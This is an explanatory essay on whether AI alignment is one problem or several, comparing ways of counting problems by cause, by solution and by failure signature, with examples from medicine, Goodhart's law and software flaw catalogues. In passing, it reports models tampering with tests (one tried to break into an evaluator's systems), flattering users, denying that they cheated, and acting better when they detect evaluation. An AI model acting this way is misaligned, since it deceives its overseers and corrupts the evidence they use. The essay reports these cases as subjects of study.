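# What makes a set of AI alignment difficulties count as one problem or several

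## What is being counted when people ask whether alignment is one problem?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. It takes separate work because developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. In much of this training, the system produces an answer or an action, a person or a program scores it, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can convey their intention only through examples and scores, and a system can do well on both without acquiring the intended aim.

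The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by a large international group, defines alignment more broadly, as a propensity to act in line with "human intentions, values, or norms". Under this definition, the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

People who work on alignment disagree about whether it is one problem or several. Some hold that one central difficulty underlies the rest, which *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* calls "a common stumbling block for all approaches". Others hold that there are many separate difficulties and that the single name hides this; Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, lists six. The introductory text *What Values May an AI Learn?* has four "key problems" concerning only the values that a system picks up in training.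 One, four and six look like rival answers to the same question, but nobody can say which is right until it is clear what is being counted.

### Failure, difficulty, cause, fix and signature

When a car does not start and the driver says that it has a problem, the driver could mean any of five things.

Suppose a car's engine does not start on Tuesday morning. The failure is that event, and if the same thing happens on Wednesday, there have been two failures. The difficulty is the standing reason such failures are hard to prevent. In this car, the battery drains overnight and the driver has no sign of it until turning the key. The cause is whatever produces the difficulty, here a broken switch that leaves the boot lamp on after the lid closes. The fix is a change that removes the difficulty, such as a new switch. Jump leads would deal with Tuesday's failure but leave the difficulty in place.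 The signature is the pattern by which a driver or mechanic recognises the trouble before knowing its cause, here a rapid clicking and a dim dashboard.

One of these can easily occur without another. A corroded battery terminal can cause the same clicking in a car whose boot lamp works properly. A mechanic could also stop the overnight drain by fitting a device that disconnects the battery whenever the car is parked, without anyone finding out about the lamp. So the question of how many problems the car has is incomplete until someone says which of the five they are counting. This rarely matters in a garage, since the driver only wants the car to start.

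In alignment, the word "problem" can refer to the same five things. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of a haiku the user has just written, whose last line has six syllables instead of five. The failure is the chatbot's reply, which calls the poem lovely and striking and mentions no fault. The difficulty is that models which learn from human ratings sometimes pander to people, and go on doing so across many conversations that no developer sees. Bengio and colleagues trace the cause to the feedback itself, because a person's approval is a flawed stand-in for good behaviour. A fix would be any change that makes the model reliably mention the extra syllable and similar faults elsewhere. The signature is praise that stays the same whether the work is good or bad, which a tester could look for by submitting some of each. Only the cause is much harder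 to establish for the chatbot than for the car, where someone can open the lid and see the lamp burning. Claims about causes in alignment are usually inferences, and people dispute them.

### Six difficulties in current AI systems

Reward misspecification is training that rewards something other than what the developers intended. It happens because developers often cannot measure what they want, so they reward a measurable proxy instead. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, the proxy was human evaluators' belief that an answer was correct. Feedback on a set of answers made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

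Goal misgeneralization can occur even when every reward is correct. The system learns a goal that fits all the feedback it received in training but departs from the intended goal in new situations. The standard example is a video-game agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, so getting the coin and going to that spot earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

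The haiku is an example of what researchers call sycophancy, where a model tells people what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or harmful. Little is at stake with a poem, but the same habit does more harm when the user shares a business plan or a guess about what a lump on their body is.

A system tampers with tests when it gets its score by interfering with the test or exploiting a gap in it, without doing the task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an example. Institute staff had accidentally misconfigured a hacking exercise so that no one could solve it. The model being tested wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

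Good behaviour only under evaluation means that a system behaves well when it recognises a test and worse when it does not, like a school kitchen that is clean only on inspection days. This also makes the evidence about the system's behaviour less reliable, because developers learn how a system behaves mainly by testing it.

Finally, there is work that people cannot check. Bengio and colleagues give the example of asking a chatbot whether a 75-year-old woman with high blood pressure, an irregular heartbeat, chronic kidney disease and a history of falls should take the blood thinner warfarin. The chatbot's answer weighs the risk of a stroke against the risk of internal bleeding and sounds sensible. A lay reader cannot tell whether it is right, and even an experienced doctor would need time and close attention. When the people who score answers have this much trouble checking them, their scores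 carry less information about correctness.

Several of these difficulties are easy to find in the models of 2026. The evidence is broadest for tampering. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI used an automated monitor to read the records of each run, and its rates are lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. The rates did not consistently rise or fall with the models' capability. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating.

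The most direct evidence on whether models behave well only under evaluation comes from a small experiment. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result is also less clear-cut than the two Fable 5.2 figures suggest, because that model also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with a flaw that nobody had planted as bait.

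Anthropic's own measurements also support this, but they don't establish the effect on behaviour. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the developer's tests of the new model, described the model's awareness of evaluation as significant and not always put into words. For the later Mythos 5.2, the company used tools that read a model's internal activity, and in 43% of audit transcripts these tied the recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no indication of which way that recognition pushed the choices, or how far. A model that recognises tests but acts as it would have anyway has a much milder difficulty than one that behaves better because it recognises them.

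Bengio and colleagues still list flattery among the known side effects of training on human ratings, but Anthropic reports that it is markedly lower in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6.

The six names refer to different sorts of thing. Reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization are ways training can go wrong, so they are close to causes. Flattery and tampering are behaviours. "Good behaviour only under evaluation" describes a pattern that an observer would see by watching a system both inside and outside its tests, so it is something like a signature. Work that people cannot check is as much a limit on the people as a property of the machine. All six are difficulties in the sense that each marks a standing reason why some kind of failure is hard to prevent. But a list of six names does not establish that alignment is six problems.

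### Three ways of counting, and why the total matters

Counting the problems on a list requires a rule for when two entries are the same problem. One rule is shared cause, under which several difficulties are one problem when the same factor produces them all. Another is shared solution, under which they are one problem when a single fix removes them all. A third is shared failure signature, under which they are one problem when the failures they lead to show the same observable pattern, whatever produced it. These rules could easily group the same difficulties differently, just as a mechanic could group the same cars differently by broken part, by repair, or by the noise the driver reported.

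The count matters because researchers already act on their estimates of it. *The hard core of alignment* argues that much technical safety work misses the hard part, and expresses the hope that a clear description of the central obstacle would save a lot of time and direct the search for solutions. If there is such an obstacle, a field with few researchers should assign many of them to it, but if there are several separate ones, that policy would leave most of the difficulties unattended.

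The number of problems counted also affects what qualifies as progress. Anthropic found less flattery in Sonnet 5 than in prior models and, in the same assessment, significantly more talk of being under evaluation. Someone who treats these as two problems will record one gain and one loss. Someone who treats them as one problem has to ask whether there was any gain at all, or whether a model that spots more tests simply flatters less during them. The published summary doesn't settle this. Grietzer describes a longer-running dispute of the same kind. Many mainstream AI researchers regard steady improvement in how reliably systems carry out tasks as alignment work, while many of those who worry about AI systems seizing power dismiss it as ordinary product development with a safety label. Grietzer thinks neither side can win that argument until both say how they believe reliability affects the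 risk of a takeover. The 2026 conference paper *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* distinguishes three concepts of alignment and argues that a realistic intervention can advance one while setting back another. If that is right, a single score for "progress on alignment" would be misleading even if each measurement behind it was sound.

The number of difficulties also affects the odds of success. Someone who believes in one central difficulty may think it close to hopeless, but a single discovery could still change the whole outlook. If there are many separate difficulties, no single discovery is enough. If all of them need solving, each one adds another way to fail, and how much this lowers the odds depends on whether solving one makes solving the others more likely. Some people reject the idea that alignment can ever be finished. *Why solving alignment is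 likely a category mistake* compares expecting someone to solve alignment to expecting a single paper called "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". On that view, even a correct count of the difficulties would not show how close anyone was to being done, because some of them would need attention for as long as people kept building the systems.

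## Does a shared cause make several difficulties one problem?

Under the shared-cause criterion, several difficulties are one problem if removing a single factor, and changing nothing else, would have prevented all of them. For example, a driver who learns that a broken lamp switch both drained the battery and kept blowing a fuse would conclude that the car has one problem, the switch.

The words "changing nothing else" matter because scrapping the car would also have prevented both complaints, but it would not have shown whether the switch caused them.

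### Testing for a cause by intervention

*The doctrine of specific etiology* (Ross 2018), a study of how medicine came to look for the causes of disease, takes its definition of causal control from the philosopher James Woodward. A factor X has causal control over an outcome Y if an intervention that changes X, and no other variable, in given background circumstances also changes Y. The intervention must not occur together with another cause of Y or affect Y by a route that bypasses X. It doesn't have to be something anyone can do. People can say that the moon causes the tides without being able to move the moon, because the claim is about what would happen if it moved.

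Suppose a developer suspects that training a chatbot on human approval ratings causes both flattery and confident wrong answers. The developer could train two copies on the same questions for the same length of time, scoring one by raters' approval and the other against checked facts. If both faults appear only in the copy trained on approval, they share a cause. If the second copy were also trained on better questions, the comparison would show very little.

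A correlation between failures is much weaker evidence of a shared cause. Suppose a survey of twenty models found that the models that flattered most also tampered most with tests. Those models might all have come from one company that used both careless raters and poorly secured tests, in which case hiring better raters would not reduce the tampering. The absence of a correlation is also weak evidence against a shared cause, since one cause can produce different failures in different systems.

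Ross finds the same weakness in definitions that equate a cause with a necessary and sufficient condition. Koplik spots are small mouth sores that occur only in measles. If they also occurred in every case of measles, they would be necessary and sufficient for it, but healing them would not cure the disease.

The German physician Robert Koch faced this difficulty with anthrax in the 1870s. Sick livestock often had rod-shaped particles in their blood, and nobody knew whether these caused the disease, resulted from it or just accompanied it. Koch grew the particles, which were bacteria, in pure culture and injected them into healthy animals. The animals reliably fell ill, and the disease never occurred without the bacteria.

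In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran a similar test on one language model. After further training on narrow bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were broadly misaligned. This fell to 0.0% when Nadaf blocked a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity throughout that training, while blocking a random set of the same size changed nothing. Adding the patterns to the original model produced misaligned answers without any training on bad advice. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have removed more than the shared factor.

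### How tuberculosis became one disease

In the early nineteenth century, doctors grouped illnesses mainly by symptoms and visible damage to the body. Consumption, also called phthisis, was a wasting disease of the lungs. Scrofula appeared as swollen glands in the neck, and lupus vulgaris as a skin disease. The literature on the small nodules called tubercles was confusing, with names such as grey tubercle, yellow tubercle, tuberculous pus and many more. According to *College of Physicians of Philadelphia*, an account of a meeting on whether tuberculosis was contagious, the number of forms of the disease was limited only by the number of writers on it.

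On 24 March 1882, Koch told an audience in Berlin that a single bacterium, the tubercle bacillus, caused tuberculosis. According to Chorba (2025), in *Themes of Holism and Reductionism*, Koch's method required an investigator to find the organism consistently in diseased tissue, isolate it and grow it in pure culture, and produce the disease in animals with the cultured organism. The first requirement establishes only a correlation. The third is an intervention, and the second ensures that nothing but the organism is introduced into the animal.

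Doctors at the time understood the difference. In July 1882, Belfield wrote to an American medical journal, in *Vienna Letter*, that everyone now accepted that the bacilli were present in tuberculous tissue and sputum. As far as Belfield could find out, nobody had yet repeated the cultivation and inoculation experiments on which the causal claim rested. Belfield trusted Koch anyway, and took it as proven that tuberculosis and consumption were "etiologically at least, identical", meaning that they had the same cause. Niemeyer, an older authority, had warned that the greatest danger for consumptives was becoming tuberculous, and Belfield thought this remark no longer had any value in pathology. Belfield also expected scrofula to turn out to be the same disease, and had heard that a Berlin pathologist had already found the bacilli in lupus.

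The words "etiologically at least" leave room for other ways of counting. *Tuberculosis, from Anatomical, Etiological, and Preventive Standpoints* quotes the pathologist Friedländer, who in 1885 still separated caseous pneumonia, caseous bronchitis and genuine tuberculosis when describing their anatomy. ("Caseous" describes dead tissue that looks like cheese.) Friedländer thought doctors should modify or drop the distinction once they considered the tissue's microscopic structure and, above all, the cause of the illness. He saw no contradiction in counting the same illnesses as three by anatomy but one by cause. Some doctors resisted treating them as one disease. In a New York debate described in *New York Letters*, A. Jacobi could explain what happened to patients with phthisis only by assuming that it was not always tuberculosis.

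When Koch redefined tuberculosis by its bacterium, he also separated cases that doctors had grouped together. Fuller explains in *Universal etiology, multifactorial diseases and the constitutive model of disease classification* that tuberculosis defined by its symptoms and nodules had several infectious causes, and a patient could have it without the tubercle bacillus. Under Koch's definition, patients without the bacillus had a different disease.

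### Does the cause define the disease?

The philosopher Alex Broadbent calls this way of thinking about disease the monocausal model. Under this model, the same cause must be present in every case of a disease, and in the right circumstances that cause must always produce the disease. Broadbent treats the model as a rule for defining diseases as well as for discovering their causes, so after Koch the bacillus is part of the meaning of "tuberculosis".

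Fuller points out how easily such a rule can produce a universal cause. Many things narrow the arteries of the heart, including smoking, poor diet and lack of exercise. Doctors could still define a new disease as "narrowing of the heart's arteries caused by smoking". Smoking would then be a cause of every case, and preventing smoking would prevent every case, but this would not help a non-smoker with narrowed arteries. Similarly, anyone could define a class of alignment failures by a favourite cause and then observe that the whole class has a single cause. The claim is informative about the world only if the failures can be identified without mentioning the cause.

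Ross thinks that talk of a single cause conflates two ideas. Single-cause specificity means that one factor alone controls whether a given case of a disease occurs. Shared-cause specificity means that the same factor, or the same combination of factors, is responsible for every case. Anthrax has both, but phenylketonuria, a disorder that severely damages the brain, has only shared-cause specificity, because every case requires the same two things, a gene variant and something in the diet. Counting by shared cause requires only shared-cause specificity, the weaker condition. When the cases of a disease turn out not to share a cause, doctors tend to revise the category. After researchers found that different patients had Parkinson's disease for entirely different reasons, some proposed dividing it. Ross describes an alternative, which is to look further along the causal chain for a process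 that all the separate causes work through.

Fuller's reply to the monocausal model is more radical, holding that even infectious diseases get their identity from what they consist of rather than from their cause. Tuberculosis is the state of being actively infected with any of a group of related bacteria, including *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, *Mycobacterium bovis* and *Mycobacterium africanum*. No single species is present in every case, yet doctors count one disease. Doctors also distinguish diseases that share a germ. Types 6 and 11 of the human papillomavirus (HPV) cause growths in the larynx in some people and genital warts in others. The bacterium that causes strep throat occasionally causes a skin infection called erysipelas. HIV weakens the immune system and so helps cause lung infections with *M. tuberculosis*, but doctors don't classify those infections as HIV disease.

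Broadbent's second demand could resolve some of these cases, because HPV produces growths in the larynx under different circumstances from those in which it produces genital warts. Fuller replies that nobody can choose the right circumstances without already knowing which infections belong together, so the classification must rest on some other principle.

These examples show that doctors don't name diseases by cause alone. They are weaker evidence against counting problems by shared cause. A health ministry planning a campaign against HPV could sensibly count laryngeal growths and genital warts as one problem, while the surgeons who remove them count them as two.

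### Going further upstream

A more serious difficulty is that the number of problems depends on how finely we describe their causes. Smart (2014), in *On the classification of diseases*, shows this with influenza. Two patients have similar symptoms and receive similar treatment, but one has the H1N1 strain and the other has H3N2. Counting these as different diseases seems too fine a distinction. Classifying by the broader kind, influenza A, would make them one disease. But HPV is also a broad kind, and classifying by it would make warts and several cancers one disease, which Smart finds strange. Finer kinds don't reliably help. Strains of H5N1 bird flu are alike enough to share a label, yet some are mild and others kill most of the birds they infect. Even exact copies of a virus can produce very different illnesses, because the patient and the surroundings also contribute.

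Smart's solution is to identify a disease by its "full-cause", the complete list of combinations of conditions that would bring it about. No two diseases would have the same list. Smart accepts that such lists may be beyond human understanding, which makes them unusable for counting diseases.

Explanations of alignment failures tend towards coarser descriptions of the cause. A model may tamper with its tests because training rewarded high scores, and rewarding high scores went wrong because the score was a proxy for what the developers wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines reward misspecification as any case where the proxy fails to rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. Since developers can't observe the true objective, they always train on some proxy, and flattery, tampering and persuasive wrong answers can all be traced back to the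 difference between the two.

The description applies to much more than that. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) counts overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of its training data, as a case of optimising a proxy. The paper also suggests that a harmful form of the effect may apply to essentially any algorithm that changes the complex environment it works in. If we trace the cause one step further back, to people building things they cannot fully specify, then all six difficulties from the previous section share it, and so do most bad software and a good deal of bad legislation.

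The intervention test puts some limit on this. Every disease requires a living patient, and so requires oxygen, but Ross observes that changing the oxygen supply controls whether an animal lives, not whether it has anthrax. "Optimising a proxy" is much like oxygen if it covers all of training, because removing it would leave no trained assistant to misbehave. A useful candidate for a shared cause must be able to vary while the system still works.

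The same cause can be described at several levels of detail, each matching a change a developer could make: replacing hurried raters with careful ones, replacing all human raters with automatic checks, or no longer using a learned score. If the cause is "hurried raters", flattery and tampering are probably separate problems, since a model can exploit a badly built test even when no human rates its output. If the cause is "a score that differs from what the developers want", they are one problem. Both descriptions can be true of the same system.

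### Joint causes, and which one gets the blame

Many failures need several factors at once, so the shared-cause criterion can group them in more than one way. Suppose a woman has HIV, and her weakened immune system lets her develop both tuberculosis and oral thrush, a yeast infection. Her neighbour, who does not have HIV, also has tuberculosis. The woman's two infections count as one problem because she would have had neither without HIV. The two cases of tuberculosis also count as one problem, because neither would have occurred without the tubercle bacillus. But the woman's thrush and her neighbour's tuberculosis have no cause in common, so the three infections can't all be one problem. They can be counted as two, but the criterion gives no reason to group one pair rather than the other.

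The same thing can happen with any list of difficulties whose causes work in combination. If flattery shares one factor with tampering, and tampering shares a different factor with behaving well only under evaluation, someone can link all three in a chain even though no single factor contributes to all of them. Alignment is one problem by shared cause only if a single factor contributes to every difficulty on the list.

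When several factors are needed, people still tend to call one of them *the* cause. Rudolf Virchow, the most eminent German pathologist of Koch's time, regarded tuberculosis as a social disease closely tied to poverty. He had also disputed the germ theory, so he and Koch disagreed about the facts. Modern tuberculosis programmes act on both poverty and the bacillus, but even people who accept that both contribute can still disagree about which is the cause, because the factor that stands out depends on which others the comparison holds fixed. In a crowded city where nearly everyone is exposed to the bacillus, the people who fall ill differ from the rest mainly in their food, housing and general health, so poverty looks like the cause. The bacillus looks like the cause when the comparison is among people who live in the same conditions and only some have been exposed.

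In AI, for example, the video-game agent ran past the coin because the coin was always in the same place during training and was later moved. People will blame the new situation if they take the training as given, or the training if they expect situations to change. They can disagree for the same reason about whether a failure comes from a bad training objective (outer misalignment) or from a system that learned the wrong goal (inner misalignment).

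Smart suggests that the causes people find most relevant are often those they can prevent or counteract. By this standard, having tonsils is a cause of tonsillitis, since surgeons can remove them. A doctor can reasonably pick out causes this way, but a count of causes may then already depend on which fixes are available.

### Goodhart's law, one name for four mechanisms

The best-known candidate for a shared cause in alignment is Goodhart's law, which in its popular form says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes the many ways in which AI systems exploit their rewards as a failure mode "unified under Goodhart's Law". Among the works it cites for this is *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which is an odd choice because that paper was written to separate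 several failures that the name had lumped together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2018), says that the law "is not a single phenomenon" and illustrates four mechanisms behind it with basketball, where height is a proxy for skill.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably lose to the best player, who is much shorter. In the simplest model, the measure *M* equals the goal *G* plus random error, so picking the option with the highest *M* selects partly for high *G* and partly for lucky errors. If the goal and the error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an option that scores 10 points above average on *M* will on average be only 5 points above average on *G*. Choosing by *M* still helps in this case, but *On Goodhart's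 law* shows that it can do harm if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of *G*, because a higher *M* then goes with a lower *G* among the top scorers. Manheim and Garrabrant regard some regressional effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, selection goes beyond the range in which the proxy worked. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a programming example. Test coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, normally goes with good testing, but an AI agent told to maximise it can write tests that run every line and check none of the logic. Staying within the range of ordinary heights or ordinary coverage would prevent extremal Goodhart but not the regressional effect.

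Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on a proxy that does not cause the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. A person looking for tall people could find them on a basketball court, but practice doesn't add height. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example for language models, in which informative answers tend to be both good and long. A program trained to score answers may then reward length, and training a model against those scores makes its answers longer but no better. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this can happen without any uncertainty or mistake about the original relationship, because the action itself breaks the link.

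Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. Players who know that a scout selects for height may lie about theirs. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story, possibly a legend, of a reward for dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. If no player knew what the scout was looking for, nobody would have a reason to lie, but a random tall man would still be unlikely to play well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial Goodhart out of its experiments because the models of 2022 were not capable enough to manipulate their scores deliberately. The model that tried to break into the UK institute's evaluation systems suggests that this reason no longer holds.

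Each of the four has a remedy that leaves at least one of the others untouched, which is good evidence that they are different mechanisms. But replacing the proxy with an exact measure of the goal would remove all of them. In chess, for example, a program can detect a win perfectly, so a system trained only to win has no gap between measure and goal to exploit. Under a literal reading of the shared-cause criterion, the four are therefore one problem.

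However, that result is partly built into the definition. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, so there can be no Goodhart effect without a proxy, just as there can be no smoking-caused narrowing of the arteries without smoking. But people can give up smoking, whereas nobody has an exact measure of what a chatbot's users want. For most AI systems, the gap between measure and goal is therefore more like oxygen than the tubercle bacillus, because every Goodhart effect depends on it but developers have to work on something more specific.

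The count of four is also unsettled. Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms and causal Goodhart into three. They also note that an adversary often works by producing one of the other effects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats the causal kind as a generalisation of the regressional kind, which would merge two of the four. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. A developer whose chatbot pads its answers needs to know which mechanism is responsible, because removing length from the score may fix the padding but won't stop a model from tampering with its tests.

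## Does a shared solution make several difficulties one problem?

Under the shared-solution criterion, difficulties count as one problem if the same repair stops them, whatever produced them. A developer applies this criterion when they treat padded answers and test tampering as separate problems because different repairs stop them.

Suppose a car's sunroof leaks because hail split the front of its rubber seal, and whistles because the sun hardened the back. A new seal would stop both, so the driver has one problem if we count by solution, but two if we count by cause. However, a mechanic could also glue the split, which would stop only the leak. Counting by solution therefore has a loose form and a strict form. In the loose form, two faults are one problem if some fix removes both, as a new seal would. In the strict form, they are one problem only if nobody can fix either without also fixing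 the other. The leak and the whistle fail the strict test because glue would fix the leak without fixing the whistle.

### Problems as aims with constraints

A theory of what problems are supports the strict form. Nickles (1978), in *Scientific Problems and Constraints*, asked how far the constraints on a problem's solution determine what the problem is. Dardashti (2021), in *A Philosophical Perspective on Problems in Physics*, summarises the answer Nickles had reached by 1981, which is that a problem is a demand to achieve a goal, plus constraints on how to achieve it. The constraints can include measurements a solution must fit, theories it must respect and methods it must use.

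For example, a driver wants the car to start every morning, for less than £50 and without a nightly chore. Disconnecting the battery by hand each evening would work and stay within the budget, but it is a nightly chore. A driver who doesn't mind the chore has an easier problem. Strictly, it is also a different problem, since any change in the constraints changes the problem, and here the change makes disconnecting the battery an acceptable solution.

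Dardashti's main example comes from particle physics. The Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts, and the standard calculation gives this value only if two enormous quantities cancel almost exactly. Many physicists find that too great a coincidence to accept. They want to explain the mass while keeping several assumptions, but each solution gives up one of them. Theories with extra dimensions give up the assumption that gravity becomes strong only at vastly higher energies. Supersymmetry, which gives every known particle an undiscovered partner, gives up the assumption that nothing new appears below those energies. Other solutions give up the requirement that the cancellation not be a coincidence. Two physicists who both want to explain the mass can therefore be working on different problems, because they disagree about what a solution may give up.

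Nickles wrote about science, but Elliott's *Research Problems* (2019) proposes a framework that covers practical problems as well as intellectual ones. Alignment needs that broader framework because its problems usually start with an aim that nobody has met, such as a chatbot that gives an honest opinion of a haiku. The constraints are what developers insist on keeping while they pursue that aim. For instance, they might want the chatbot to stay polite and cost no more to run.

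If the goal and constraints determine what counts as a solution, two descriptions state equivalent problems when exactly the same things would solve both. Dardashti states the condition in these terms. This is the strict form of the shared-solution criterion, because nobody can solve one problem without solving the other.

Physicists' habits also favour the strict form. Supporters of supersymmetry argued that it could solve the problem of the Higgs mass, explain dark matter, explain why there is more matter than antimatter, and make the strengths of three fundamental forces meet at high energy. Dardashti's list of unsolved problems in physics includes these as four separate problems, whereas the loose form of the criterion would count them as one. The argument for supersymmetry also depended on their being separate, because a theory that solves four problems is much more impressive than a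 theory that solves one.

### Uploading as a solution to alignment

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* gives an example of how adding a constraint changes the alignment problem. It first defines the problem as building the preferences of any chosen person into a machine smarter than they are. The post then points out that mind uploading would meet this definition. The machine would begin as an unintelligent scanner pointed at the chosen person. It would scan the person's brain and simulate it in enough detail that the copy behaves as the person would. The builders could make the copy smarter than the original by letting it almost stop time whenever it wanted to think.

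The definition allows this solution, but the post calls it "spurious". Brain scanning is at least decades behind AI, so AI developers can't wait for it. The second definition is therefore to build an intelligent machine that quickly learns to share a person's preferences without damaging them. Uploading no longer qualifies, because the copy starts with the person's preferences instead of learning them.

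It is debatable whether the second definition changes the problem or only states it better. Dardashti distinguishes spelling out a constraint that everyone had assumed, which leaves the set of solutions roughly unchanged, from adding one that nobody had recognised, which removes some solutions. A reader who always assumed that a solution had to be ready in time for advanced AI will think that the second definition merely spells this out. A neuroscientist who works on brain scanning may think that it replaces the problem with a different one. If a laboratory announced a working brain scanner tomorrow, the two could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether anyone had solved alignment.

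### Turning one problem into another

Two problems with different solutions can also be linked if a solution to one can be converted into a solution to the other. Computer scientists call this reduction. Problem B reduces to problem A if anyone who can solve A can use that solution, with modest extra work, to solve B.

Multiplication, for example, reduces to squaring. To multiply 7 by 5, take their sum, 12, and their difference, 2. A quarter of 12 squared is 36, a quarter of 2 squared is 1, and 36 minus 1 is 35. In general,

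*ab* = (*a* + *b*)²/4 − (*a* − *b*)²/4.

Before calculators, people multiplied large numbers by adding, subtracting and looking up quarter squares in printed tables. Squaring a number is multiplying it by itself, so a machine that can square or multiply can do both, given some addition and subtraction.

The idea is useful only if the extra work is limited. With unlimited work, every solvable problem reduces to every other, because someone can ignore the given solution and solve the new problem from scratch. Computer scientists usually require that the extra work grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

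A problem is complete for a set of problems if solving it would yield solutions to all of them. A standard example is exam timetabling, in which a university must fit its exams into a fixed number of slots so that no student has two at once. Finding such a timetable can be very hard, but checking a proposed one is quick. Computer scientists have proved that every problem whose proposed answers are quick to check reduces to this one, so a fast method for timetables would also give a fast method for packing lorries and solving enormous sudokus. Many other problems are complete for the same set, and any two of them reduce to each other.

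Nickles argues in *Problem reduction* that relations like these matter in their own right and generally matter more to scientific method than reductions of one theory to another. These relations also show how much a count of problems by solution can differ from a count by cause.

Suppose a man's house key is in his locked car and his car key is in his locked house. The lockouts have separate causes, since the wind slammed the front door and the car locked itself automatically. But if a locksmith opens either one, the man can get the key to the other. Each problem reduces to the other, so he needs only one of them solved. Now suppose the key to his locked shed is also in the house. Opening the house or the car is then enough to get him into all three, so each of those two is complete for the set. The shed isn't complete, because it has no keys in it and opening it wouldn't help him get into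 the house or the car.

*The hard core of alignment* makes a similar claim about uploading and alignment, that for the post's author each problem reduces to the other. Uploading would solve alignment as the post first defines it, and a machine aligned with the author would presumably produce an upload, because the author would want one. The second reduction fails for anyone who would hate to be copied, because a machine aligned with them would not upload them. Even where both reductions hold, the obstacles are very different. Uploading needs better scanners, and the author guesses that the world's best neuroscientists could not yet write code that would reliably run a scan. The worry about machines that learn a person's preferences is that a capable learner may interfere with its own training.

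This is why the post distinguishes its target, the "hard core", from a complete problem. There may be many problems that are "complete for unclear reasons", and finding one may not explain much. For example, knowing that timetabling is complete tells a university administrator that it is hard, but doesn't explain why.

Among the six difficulties found in current AI systems, work that people cannot check is the strongest candidate for a complete problem, but solving it would not solve all the others. If raters could easily check any answer, developers could reward correct answers rather than convincing ones, and confident wrong answers would lose much of their advantage in training. A chatbot's flattery about a haiku would also be easier to penalise. Solving flattery would not solve the checking problem, since a chatbot could stop flattering people and still give advice on warfarin that no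 patient can assess. Better checking during training would not have helped with the agent that ran past the coin, because its rewards there were already correct.

### How the CVE programme counts software flaws

People who catalogue software vulnerabilities have to apply a rule for counting them. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly disclosed security flaw an identifier, or CVE ID, so that software companies, security researchers and hospital IT departments can be sure they are discussing the same one. Many organisations assign these IDs, including software suppliers, researchers and national response teams. If two of them give the same flaw separate IDs, a hospital may waste time on something it has already repaired. A hospital may also repair only one of two flaws that share an ID and believe it has repaired both.

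The programme used to count flaws mainly by type. *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), a report by the research institute HSSEDI for the US Department of Homeland Security, explains that flaws of different types got different IDs, while two flaws of the same type in the same version of a product shared one. Someone who reported five such flaws over 24 hours got one ID for all five, even if they sent five separate reports.

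The security community had not agreed whether a flaw's "type" meant its cause, its impact or the way an attacker would exploit it. Buffer overflows show how this affects a count. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than it has reserved memory for, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. When the programme began, it seemed natural to group many overflows under one ID because they shared a cause: the developer had not considered that input might be too long. By 2016, people also used "buffer overflow" for the end result of an unrelated coding error, so the term could refer to an effect as well as a cause.

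HSSEDI proposed assigning IDs by whether flaws can be fixed independently, instead of by type. A flaw that can be fixed independently of the others would get its own ID. Flaws would share an ID if they can't be fixed independently or if it is unclear whether they can. HSSEDI wanted the change for practical reasons, since analysts would no longer have to research the exact type of each flaw. It expected this to cut the time for assigning an ID by about 10%, but also to leave some entries with less technical information.

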